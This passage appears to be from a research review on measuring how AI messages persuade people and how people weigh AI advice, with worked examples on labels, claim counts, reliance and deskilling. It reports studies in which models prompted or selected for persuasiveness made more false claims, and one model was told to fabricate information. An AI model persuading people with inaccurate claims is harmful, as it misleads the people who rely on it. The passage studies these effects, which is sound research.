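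In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured judgements directly. They showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly labelled the message as written by an expert AI model, labelled it as written by a human policy expert, or left it unlabelled. Of the people given the AI label, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those given the human label.

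Support rose by an average of 9.7 points on a scale of 100. The study had no group without a message, but the comparisons between labels don't need one:

| Comparison | Difference in support | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI label compared with human label | −1.0 points | −2.9 to +0.8 |
| AI label compared with no label | +0.1 points | −1.7 to +2.0 |

Calling the author an AI instead of a human expert could therefore have reduced the message's effect by up to about 30%, but probably not more. This limit is tighter than the one from the Overt condition. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped people who did not believe their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.8 points (p = 0.063). That comparison is less reliable because people who believe an AI label may differ from people who believe a human one. Older participants did respond 3.1 points less to the AI label than to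 the human one.

The experiment isolates only part of the source pathway. Both labels described an expert, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a source seems incompetent. Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message and 31% thought an AI had, so most of that group still had a belief about the source. Gallegos and colleagues also chose topics on which few people had firm views, and asked the model for arguments based on evidence and expert endorsement. Such arguments may depend less on who wrote them than a personal story does.

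Results from conversations about conspiracy theories support the same conclusion. *Just the Facts* reports that *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found similar reductions in belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concludes that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite being perceived as AI, not because of it.

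Trust nevertheless seems to make some difference. *Just the Facts* pooled its second experiment with the two from 2024 and found that the AI's effect was 2.1 points larger for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. The effect was still 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. The experiments did not randomise trust, so people who trust AI may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

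*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* provides experimental evidence that beliefs about the source can matter. People in the stronger of two treatments rated the AI's persuasiveness 0.31 standard deviations lower and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again. A label that identifies the author as an AI does not show which side the AI favours, and people may care more about that than about whether the author is an AI.

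## Which features of an AI's messages change minds?

Changing one feature of a message's text without changing the others is much harder than changing only its label, so most experiments on AI persuasion randomise the model or its instructions instead. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of four chatbots and one of two prompts, one of which told the chatbot to persuade with information. A different model or prompt can change the number of factual claims, the tone, the length and the accuracy all at once.

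Suppose the firm in the halting example tries two prompts for its AI, with these invented results.

| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Words | Wrong claims | Analysts who halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be persuasive | 8 | 300 | 5% | 52% |
| Use facts and evidence | 20 | 600 | 15% | 59% |

If a coin toss decides which prompt each analyst's AI receives, the firm can learn that the second prompt raises halting by 7 points, but not whether the extra claims, words or errors caused the increase. Attributing the whole increase to the 12 extra claims gives 7/12 = 0.58 points per claim, which is right only if the prompt affects decisions in no other way. If longer answers look more thorough and this alone adds 4 points, each claim adds only 3/12 = 0.25 points.

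### Texts that never recur and conversations that two parties write

Researchers need to compare features of texts rather than exact texts. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, give the example of an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students. Almost no description appears twice in the records, so she can't compare groups of courses that share one. Even if she could identify the best description in the catalogue, it might be for organic chemistry, and she couldn't use it for a statistics course. She needs to know which features raise enrolment and which of those she can change.

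In a conversation, participants help shape the treatment they receive. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experiment that randomly assigns people to a civil or a rude chatbot and then asks about their attitudes to democratic institutions. A therapist assigned to the rude chatbot soon calms it down, while an internet troll insults it and the exchange escalates. Both are in the same condition but have very different conversations, and whatever causes that difference may also affect their views of democracy. The experiment can identify the effect of being assigned to a rude chatbot, but measuring the effect of a rude conversation requires further assumptions.

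The same problem affects counts of claims, because a curious participant may get the AI to make more claims and also be easier to persuade. Researchers can avoid this by comparing averages across randomly assigned prompts, since each prompt gets a similar mix of people. But the features of the AI's messages still vary together from one prompt to the next.

### Separating one feature from the rest of a text

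Researchers often don't know in advance which features matter. If they test 200 features that have no effect, about 10 will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, therefore recommend discovering features on one part of the data and estimating their effects on another. Splitting the data evenly makes the margin of error about 40% wider than using all the data would. Researchers also have to choose the split before they know which features they will find and how much data they will need to test them.

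Fong and Grimmer ran an early experiment of this kind. They showed 1,886 voters biographies of congressional candidates from Wikipedia and asked for ratings from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A statistical model found ten features in the texts, and the one for military experience was associated with warmer ratings. Splitting the data protects against chance findings, but it doesn't remove confounding, since biographies that mention military service may also differ in length or in the education or family life they describe.

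Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tried to adjust for the rest of the text. They had the language model Llama 3 repeat each biography and recorded the model's internal representation of the text, a list of 4,096 numbers. A neural network then condensed these numbers into a summary of whatever else in the biography predicted the ratings, and they compared biographies that had similar summaries but differed in military background. They couldn't adjust for the full list of numbers because it also encodes military background, so two biographies with identical numbers would also have the same military background.

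A military background raises a candidate's rating by an estimated 4.9 points (95% interval 1.9 to 8.6). Two older methods gave estimates of −4.3 and +45.7 points on the same data. Those methods adjusted for information that almost perfectly predicted which biographies included a military background, so there were no comparable biographies without one.

The estimate of 4.9 is more believable, but nobody knows the true effect. The researchers also identified military background by three keywords ("military", "veteran" and "army"), which could pick up a candidate who merely sat on a veterans' affairs committee. Their simulations are better evidence, because there they knew the true effect. The method worked well when the feature could vary independently of the rest of the text, but it and the competing methods failed when the two overlapped heavily.

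Separability requires that a feature can be changed without changing the confounding features, which is difficult for the features that interest AI researchers. A writer can't add claims to a message without making it longer or cutting something else, so adding claims at the same length and adding them on top of the existing text are different treatments. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (Nakamura and Imai, 2026) makes a similar point about ideology. Changing a passage's ideological orientation necessarily changes its rhetoric and content, so those changes are part of the treatment and researchers shouldn't adjust for them.

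An argument's position in a text can also matter. Nakamura and Imai reanalysed an experiment in which people read randomly assembled arguments for supporting protesters in Hong Kong. The effect of mentioning America's legal commitment to Hong Kong depended on where in the text it appeared. Counting the arguments would not reveal this.

### Nineteen models and eight prompts

The largest study of AI persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people in the UK. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

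The researchers randomised the model, any extra training for persuasion, the prompt, whether the AI had information about the participant, and whether the participant had a conversation or read a 200-word message. Because they randomised these, the gains below are causal effects.

| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4o) | 6.1 points | +2.9 |
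| Conversation instead of one message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | +3.6 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt to persuade | 8.3 | +2.3 |
| Reward model chooses each reply (open models) | 7.3 | +2.3 |
| Reward model chooses each reply (developers' own models) | 9.8 | +0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations (open models) | 7.3 | +0.3, not significant |
| Information about the participant | 8.5 | +0.4 |

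The reward model is a second AI that picks, from at least 12 draft replies at each turn, the one it predicts will persuade most. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training, meaning any training after a model's initial training on text, increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and that prompting increased it by 27%. Some strategies that psychologists favour did worse than the basic prompt, including appeals to the participant's own moral values and "deep canvassing", which draws out people's views before arguing. The AI may have carried them out badly, so the result doesn't show that they fail when humans use them.

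A newer version of GPT-4o persuaded people by 3.5 points more than an older version thought to be the same size. The researchers attribute this large gain to post-training, but the developer's methods are not public. Random assignment therefore shows that the newer version was more persuasive, but not which change made it so.

### Counting the claims

To explain these gains, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. They used GPT-4o, whose counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on 198 sampled messages (r = 0.87). The prompt telling the model to use facts and evidence produced the most claims and the most persuasion. Across the eight prompts, the average correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, and each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

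The researchers had registered this analysis in advance, and the prompts were assigned at random, so curious participants can't explain the correlation. It is still a correlation between two things that the prompts changed. There were only eight prompts, and the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The prompt to use facts ranked highest on both measures, so it may contribute much of the correlation by itself. That prompt may also have made the AI sound more confident or more expert.

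The reward model's results can be used to check the figure of 0.30 points per claim. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' output, which should produce a gain of 1.15 × 0.30 = 0.35 points. The actual gain was 2.3 points, so the extra claims would explain only about 15% of it. Either the reward model had its effect mainly in another way, such as by choosing better arguments, or each claim had a much larger effect in these conversations.

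Across all the randomised conditions, the researchers estimate that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers. Information density is therefore plausibly a major cause of persuasion, though it leaves over half of the overall variation unexplained. The conspiracy-belief experiments are consistent with this, since most of the effect disappeared when the AI had to argue without facts or reasoning.

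### Slowing the AI down

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, changed people's views on UK policies. The AI models shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. They also wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

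The researchers then limited some of the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed. They also coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Persuader | Words per message | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | About 37 | – |
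| Restricted AI | 55 | About 12 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | About 4.6 | −4.1 points |

The restriction removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, leaving a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to +1.6). The AI therefore needed its greater output to beat them. But the restriction cut length, speed and claims together, so the result doesn't show which of the three mattered.

Participants' ratings suggest that the AI's claims did more to change minds than rapport did. The restriction lowered ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much people learned by about 12 points each, but lowered ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment by only 6 or 7. However, people gave these ratings after the conversation, so being persuaded may have raised them.

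Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 conditions. The last two rows of the table fit this relationship badly. The restricted AI made 12 claims and the coached debaters made 4.6 (calculated from the reported effect of coaching, which added about 1.6 claims, or 54%), yet the AI persuaded people no better. If going from 12 claims to 37 adds 4.2 points, the same relationship implies that going from 4.6 to 12 should add about 3.6, which is well outside the interval for the difference between the two.

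Perhaps the debaters persuaded people more with each claim, or perhaps length and speed affect persuasion separately from the number of claims. When the researchers included the numbers of claims and words in the same statistical model, the number of claims had the stronger association with persuasion, but that comparison wasn't randomised. A better test would hold the length and speed of the AI's messages constant and randomly vary the number of claims.

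Even if claims do persuade, it isn't clear why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing them. The difference would matter to the firm, because an analyst who responds to quantity alone could be swayed by twenty weak points.

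### Whether false claims persuade

In the *Science* experiments, another AI fact-checked the models' claims and rated 81% of them accurate, but some of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Prompting models to use facts lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and for GPT-4.5 from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered accuracy among the open models by 2.2 points. The comparisons were randomised, so the prompt and the reward model caused these drops.

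The errors did not necessarily cause the persuasion. A model that has to produce many claims may run out of true ones. To test whether false claims affect persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so the test was unlikely to detect an effect in either direction.

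The researchers also compared conditions with the same total number of claims, and found no sign that conditions with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive. The errors therefore look more like a by-product of making so many claims than a source of persuasion. Training on successful conversations made the open models 4.9 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness about the same, so accuracy and persuasion don't always conflict.

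False claims may be as persuasive as true ones. In the study with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants were also poor at spotting inaccurate claims, since the share of such claims barely correlated with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

### From beliefs to acts

All these results concern what people said they believed, but the experiments with real petitions suggest that information matters less for what people do. The first experiment compared 15 conditions (five models, each with three kinds of prompt), and the second compared eight persuasion strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how much they had learned. The intervals are approximate and follow from the number of conditions.

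| Correlation across conditions | First experiment (15 conditions) | Second experiment (8 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
| Learning and effect on support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

Conditions in which people said they learned more also had larger effects on support for the petition, but not on signing. The two experiments collected nearly 18,000 responses, but each correlation uses only 15 or 8 data points, so the uncertainty intervals are wide. Sampling error alone would produce about a third of the variation in signing among the eight strategies. The correlation analyses were exploratory in the first experiment and preregistered in the second.

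The randomised comparison of strategies is better evidence. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support, but it was the least effective of the eight at getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies.

One explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. Suppose half of a group of 100 people oppose a petition, and the other half support it but haven't signed. An AI that gives many facts might raise the opponents' average support from 20 to 40 on a 100-point scale, which raises the whole group's average by 10 points but produces no signatures. Another AI might help 20 supporters plan when and how to sign, which produces 20 signatures but changes nobody's opinion. The exploratory results fit this pattern, since effects on attitudes were concentrated among people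 who did not already support the petition, and effects on action among those who did.

An analyst deciding whether to halt a project may already expect it to fail but hesitate because she would have to defend the decision to her manager. More evidence of failure wouldn't help her much, but an AI's draft of her explanation might. If the firm measured only what analysts believed about the project, it would conclude that the evidence had more influence than the draft.

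Telling people what an action will achieve may persuade them more than telling them about the issue. In another experiment in the study with debaters, an AI tried to raise money for Save the Children by explaining what individual donations accomplish. People gave an average of about 15p more from a £1 bonus after talking to it than after talking to professional canvassers. But every AI fundraiser had the same instructions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of this information. Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion strategies the researchers asked about, including appeals to emotion and regret. This suggests that the ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

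## How is useful information separated from poor use of it?

To measure whether people make good use of a message, researchers compare their decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker, who combines the same evidence using Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Knowing which features of the message change people's minds isn't enough to measure this.

Suppose an analyst answers yes-or-no questions about projects and is right 70% of the time without help. An AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

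| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 56% | 14% |
| Analyst wrong | 24% | 6% |

The analyst and the AI disagree on 38% of the questions, and the AI is right on 24/38 = 63% of those. An ideal decision-maker who knows only the two answers therefore follows the AI whenever they disagree, and is right 56 + 24 = 80% of the time. An analyst who follows the AI in a random half of the disagreements is right 56 + 12 + 7 = 75% of the time. The AI's information could have raised the analyst's accuracy by 10 points (80 − 70), but it raised it by only 5 (75 − 70) because the analyst lost the other 5 (80 − 75) by using it poorly.

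An AI that was right only 75% of the time would produce the same 5-point gain if the analyst always followed it. The firm should then look for a better AI, whereas in the first case it should help its analysts use the one they have. The firm can't tell from the total effect alone which problem it has.

### The value of information and the behavioural penalty

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, put this subtraction in a general form:

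Realised gain = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is the improvement an ideal decision-maker would get from adding the AI's information to the person's own. The behavioural penalty is what the person loses by departing from the ideal decision. The paper's theorem shows that, for certain ways of scoring errors, including squared error, this penalty equals the average distance between people's decisions and the ideal ones.

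In the earlier example of numerical advice, the analyst moved her estimate from 100 days to 130 after the AI suggested 160. If the AI's estimate deserves twice the weight of hers, the ideal answer is 140. Her answer is 10 days too low, so her penalty in squared error is 10² = 100. Researchers who know the right weights can calculate this before anyone knows how long the project will take.

The marginal value can differ greatly from the AI's value on its own. An AI that reads the same X-ray as an expert may be accurate but add almost nothing to what the expert already knows. Two sources can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, with a physician and an AI that each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%.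 After two independent flags, it is 83%. If treatment requires a 50% chance of disease, it is justified only when both the physician and the AI flag the patient.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The 83% is right only if the two sources make their errors independently. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating overlapping sources as independent.

Suppose the analyst and the AI in the first example rely on the same supplier's report, so that she is wrong whenever the AI is. Both are right on 70% of questions, only the AI is right on 10%, and both are wrong on 20%. When they agree, they are right 70/90 = 78% of the time. If she assumed their errors were independent, she would put the figure at 56/62 = 90%. If she should halt a project only when she is at least 85% sure, she would then halt projects that she should have left running.

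Amin and colleagues model this as a person and an AI each drawing clues from the same pool. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how reliable each source is but combines them as if they had no clues in common. The table applies their formulas to a case in which the person's clues, the AI's clues and the person's background knowledge are equally informative. The figures are percentages of the squared error the person would make alone.

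| Overlap | Value of the AI's information | Behavioural penalty | Realised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.0% | 0.6% | 24.4% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 3.2% | 11.1% |
| 80% | 5.3% | 7.5% | −2.2% |

When the overlap is 80%, the person does worse with the AI than without it, even though the AI is as accurate as the person and ideal use of it would still help.

The model predicts that when the overlap between the person's information and the AI's is below half, advice helps however weak the AI is. Above half, a weak AI makes decisions worse and a strong enough one improves them. If the overlap is more than 75% in this example, any AI strong enough to help the person would do even better alone. At lower overlaps, the two can do better together than either could alone, until the AI becomes so accurate that a person who counts shared evidence twice only makes the result worse. The prediction that the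 AI can do better alone depends on people never learning to correct this mistake, because an ideal decision-maker would always add something to the AI's information.

The paper doesn't test any of this on people and leaves measuring overlap to future work. It argues that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, but this assumes that a better AI draws more clues at random from the same pool. Giving the AI a new source, such as web search, could change the overlap.

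### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

People can misuse advice by following it too often or too rarely, or by following it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates the losses from these two kinds of error. It measures reliance by the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the AI.

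Suppose half the project files are clear to the analyst, and she gets 90% of those right. On the other half she has to guess and gets 50% right, so she is right 70% of the time overall. The AI is right 80% of the time on both kinds of file. The ideal decision-maker keeps the analyst's answer on the clear files and takes the AI's on the others, and so is right (90 + 80) / 2 = 85% of the time. This decision-maker follows the AI in 25 of every 38 disagreements.

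An analyst who follows the AI in a random half of the disagreements is still right 75% of the time, 10 points below the ideal. To divide those 10 points, Guo and colleagues introduce a third decision-maker, who must follow the AI as often as the analyst does but chooses the best cases for it. In this example, the best cases are all ones where the analyst can only guess, and this decision-maker is right 81.4% of the time.

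Reliance loss = 85 − 81.4 = 3.6 points

Discrimination loss = 81.4 − 75 = 6.4 points

The paper then divides both losses by the ideal decision-maker's lead over the better of the person and the AI alone, which here is 85 − 80 = 5 points. In the first example, where the analyst had no clear files, that lead was zero. Nobody could have beaten the AI, so an experiment on such a task could not show a person and an AI doing better together than either alone. Guo and colleagues found nearly the same situation in Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination would have added little.

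The usual definition of over-reliance counts every acceptance of wrong advice, which is also misleading in the first example. It would label the ideal decision-maker over-reliant in 14 disagreements per 100 questions, even though no other rule would give more right answers.

The distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve results further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people were relying on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would probably have helped little.

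The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because the benchmark is hard to estimate. If each case appears only once in the data, a calculation that fits the data perfectly always picks the recommendation that turned out to be right, if there was one. In the first example, such a calculation would score 94%, failing only when both sources are wrong, although the best anyone could do is 80%. The extra 14 points would count as discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues used this overfitted version for their main results, and report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases, which gives a lower limit.

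### Why people made too little use of an AI fact-checker

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky investigated why people make poor use of information. In 2024, they asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and beside each statement they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true. In a second stage, other participants judged statements under five arrangements, including one with no AI assessment.

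In the first stage, participants were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o alone would have been (73.3%). When the AI's probability was 50%, participants were still right 62% of the time, so their own judgement added something. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than if they had adopted the AI's answer, which Agarwal and colleagues call under-response.

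In the second stage, accuracy was 68.9% without the AI's probability and 72.3% with it. To see how much better people could have done, the researchers fitted a statistical rule that predicted the truth from the participant's final probability and the AI's. The rule was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the participants across both stages. Errors in combining evidence therefore caused at least 7.7% of the wrong answers. The true share could be higher, because people may have known things that their stated probability didn't reflect.

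Under-response could mean that people trusted the AI too little or that they trusted their own evidence too much. To separate these, the researchers first used the group without AI assessments to measure how strong people's own evidence was. If statements that people rate 90% likely turn out to be true 75% of the time, their evidence justifies a probability of 75%. The researchers then estimated how strong this evidence would be among people who did see the AI's probability, allowing for the possibility that they put in less effort. They matched the strongest evidence to the highest final probabilities, the next strongest to the next highest, and so on, to work out how people combined their own evidence with the AI's.

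People gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight but put far too much weight on their own evidence. In a simpler version of the model, where the ideal weight on each is 1, the estimated weights were 0.8 on the AI's probability and 1.6 on the person's own evidence.

Suppose true and false statements are equally common, a person's own evidence makes a statement 70% likely to be true, and the AI puts it at 25%. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, which gives 7/3 × 1/3 = 0.78, or a probability of 44%, so the best answer is "false". With the estimated weights of 1.6 on the person's own evidence and 0.8 on the AI, the odds are (7/3)^1.6 × (1/3)^0.8 = 1.61, or 62%, and the person answers "true". Changing only the AI's weight to 1 lowers the probability to 56%, so the answer is still "true", but changing only the weight on the person's own evidence to 1 lowers it to 49%, and the answer becomes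 "false".

The full results follow the same pattern. Removing overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points out of a possible 2.2, while removing neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1.

People also put in less effort when they saw the AI's probability. They spent 3.7 fewer seconds on each statement, out of about 48, and searched less. Effort fell most when the AI was confident, but this did little harm. The chance that a person's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by only 0.1 percentage points across all statements, and by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated below 25%.

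Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this analysis of causes. It assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and that seeing the AI's probability affects people's own evidence only through the measured changes in effort. The result may apply only to amateurs. An earlier study that Agarwal co-wrote found that professional radiologists gave a weight of 0.87 to their own evidence and 0.26 to the AI's, so their main error was neglecting the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the results differ because professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, although the two studies also used different tasks and AI systems.

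As AI improves, people lose more accuracy by responding too little to it. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, was right on 86.4% of the statements. The researchers predict that people would be right only 83.0% of the time if they responded to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

### More to look at, but no better judgement

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people use AI advice better when they can see the basis for it. The 240 participants, who all had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. They had advice from an AI that was correct for 75% of the cars. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or all of these.

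| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| Explanation added | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| Both added | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

With both additions, people followed right advice about 10 points more often and wrong advice about 8 points more often. Their decisions improved mainly because the AI was usually right, and always following it would have raised their accuracy further, to 75%. The gain from the separate verdicts was about 2 points and narrowly missed significance (one-sided p = 0.074), while the gain from explanations was about 3 points (one-sided p = 0.025).

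Showing participants the separate verdicts changed their behaviour only when the verdicts agreed with each other. In those cases, participants followed right advice more often (80.0% of the time, compared with 70.8% without the separate verdicts) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its two verdicts agreed or not, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Participants may have treated two outputs of one model as independent confirmation, an error called correlation neglect, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. The results for wrong advice when the verdicts agreed also come from only eight cars.

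Help from an AI can also spread its errors to people who would have avoided them. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour. In one item, a user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and raters picked the better of two nearly identical replies. One ended by asking about a film the user had watched, and the other with a general summary. The user and all three unassisted raters preferred the reply that mentioned the film.

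Three other raters saw candidate answers with an AI's reasons, one of which was that the question about the film seemed out of place. Another three worked through smaller questions that a second AI had already answered, and one of those answers was that the reference was irrelevant. All six raters chose the other reply.

The example shows how all the raters can come to share an AI's objection, but "error" here means only disagreement with the user's preference. The raters did not see the earlier conversation, which might have explained the film. Shi and colleagues also found the pattern across the whole collection. On questions that the AI Claude Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, the most common answer among three raters was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with candidate answers from Sonnet. The study's records don't show that raters were assigned at random, so differences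 between the raters could explain part of the drop.

### What the benchmark takes for granted

The benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who knows how accurate each source is, how far the sources' errors overlap and what counts as a good decision. Real people often know none of these things, so some of what is judged as poor use against this benchmark may be reasonable.

If the analyst in the first example believes that the AI is right only 60% of the time, she has good reason to keep her own answers, and she will be right 70% of the time. Under the benchmark, she loses 10 points for misusing the advice, but her reasoning may be sound and she may only need to know the AI's record. Similarly, nobody had told the participants who judged car prices that agreement between the two verdicts meant nothing, and they received no feedback that could have taught them this.

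Whether the analyst should follow the AI's advice also depends on her goals. Suppose the AI recommends halting a project, she thinks it should continue, and halting it needlessly would be three times as bad as continuing it needlessly. She should halt only if she is more than 75% sure that halting is right. The AI is right in only 63% of disagreements, so she should let the project continue. A benchmark that counts only right answers would record this as under-reliance. The advice may even change how bad each error seems to her, in which case no single weighting of the errors describes her decisions both with and without the AI.

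If the analyst in the first example always follows the AI, she will be right 80% of the time, the same as the AI. If she follows it in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right 75% of the time, the average of her own 70% accuracy and the AI's 80%. Neither result depends on whether her errors are independent of the AI's. But how much their errors overlap determines how sure she should be when she and the AI agree, so it matters whenever a decision requires a certain level of confidence.

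Researchers can estimate some quantities without a full model of how people think. To detect under-response, Agarwal and colleagues needed only the AI's adjusted probabilities and how often participants were right at each one. When participants saw a probability of 81%, they were right 78% of the time, but always answering "true" in those cases would have made them right about 81% of the time. This comparison holds regardless of what participants believed about the AI or how hard they tried, though it assumes that the goal is to be right as often as possible.

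The researchers also used these shares to predict accuracy under arrangements they had not yet tried. The predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. All of them came within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people without AI assessments, who were right 68.9% of the time instead of the predicted 67.3%, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for people.

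Amin and colleagues object that this assumption usually fails when people and the AI share evidence. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's probabilities correlated only weakly with those of unaided people (0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones). The method's success there is therefore weak evidence that it would work when a radiologist and an AI read the same scan.

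## How are the effects of repeated use separated from the first effect?

An analyst who has used an AI on 99 projects may judge the hundredth differently from a colleague who has never used one, even if neither has the AI for that project. She may have learned when its advice is good, stopped reading its messages or lost the habit of checking. Researchers who switch the AI on for some cases and off for others usually ignore these effects. They use the cases without the AI to measure how people work without it, although the same people had its advice on earlier cases.

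*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models how such a trial can mislead. In one model, a judge wants to be consistent and follows a risk score only if it has appeared in more than a certain share of past cases, say 60%. In a long trial that shows the score in half the cases, the judge will almost always ignore it, and the estimated effect will be close to zero. If the court then showed the score in every case, the judge would always follow it. In two other models, the judge responds less to the score after seeing many high-risk ratings or after seeing errors in the score. The trial's designers influence these responses when they choose how often to show the score, where to set the threshold for high risk and which algorithm to test.

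In the bail trial that Imai and colleagues analysed, one judge saw the score in half the cases. The analysis depends on there being no such carry-over between cases. Wang and Baiocchi report that a test found no sign of it, but that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

### Four effects instead of one

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects on a person's decision at a given time. Each effect compares the average result under two histories of use. In a hypothetical example, analysts have reached their hundredth project, and the firm checks whether each decision is right.

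| AI on projects 1 to 99 | AI on project 100 | Right decisions on project 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| Yes | Yes | 70% |
| Yes | No | 64% |

Let R(past, now) be the share of right decisions, with 1 for having the AI and 0 for working without it. The four effects are:

Global effect = R(1, 1) − R(0, 0) = 70 − 70 = 0 points

Immediate effect = R(0, 1) − R(0, 0) = 78 − 70 = +8 points

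Habituation effect = R(1, 1) − R(0, 1) = 70 − 78 = −8 points

Skilling effect = R(1, 0) − R(0, 0) = 64 − 70 = −6 points

The global effect is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because R(0, 1) cancels. A firm that measured only the global effect would conclude that the AI makes no difference, even though it helps newcomers and repeated use then removes the benefit. The skilling effect concerns decisions that people make after losing the AI, so it is not part of the sum. People usually call a negative skilling effect "deskilling".

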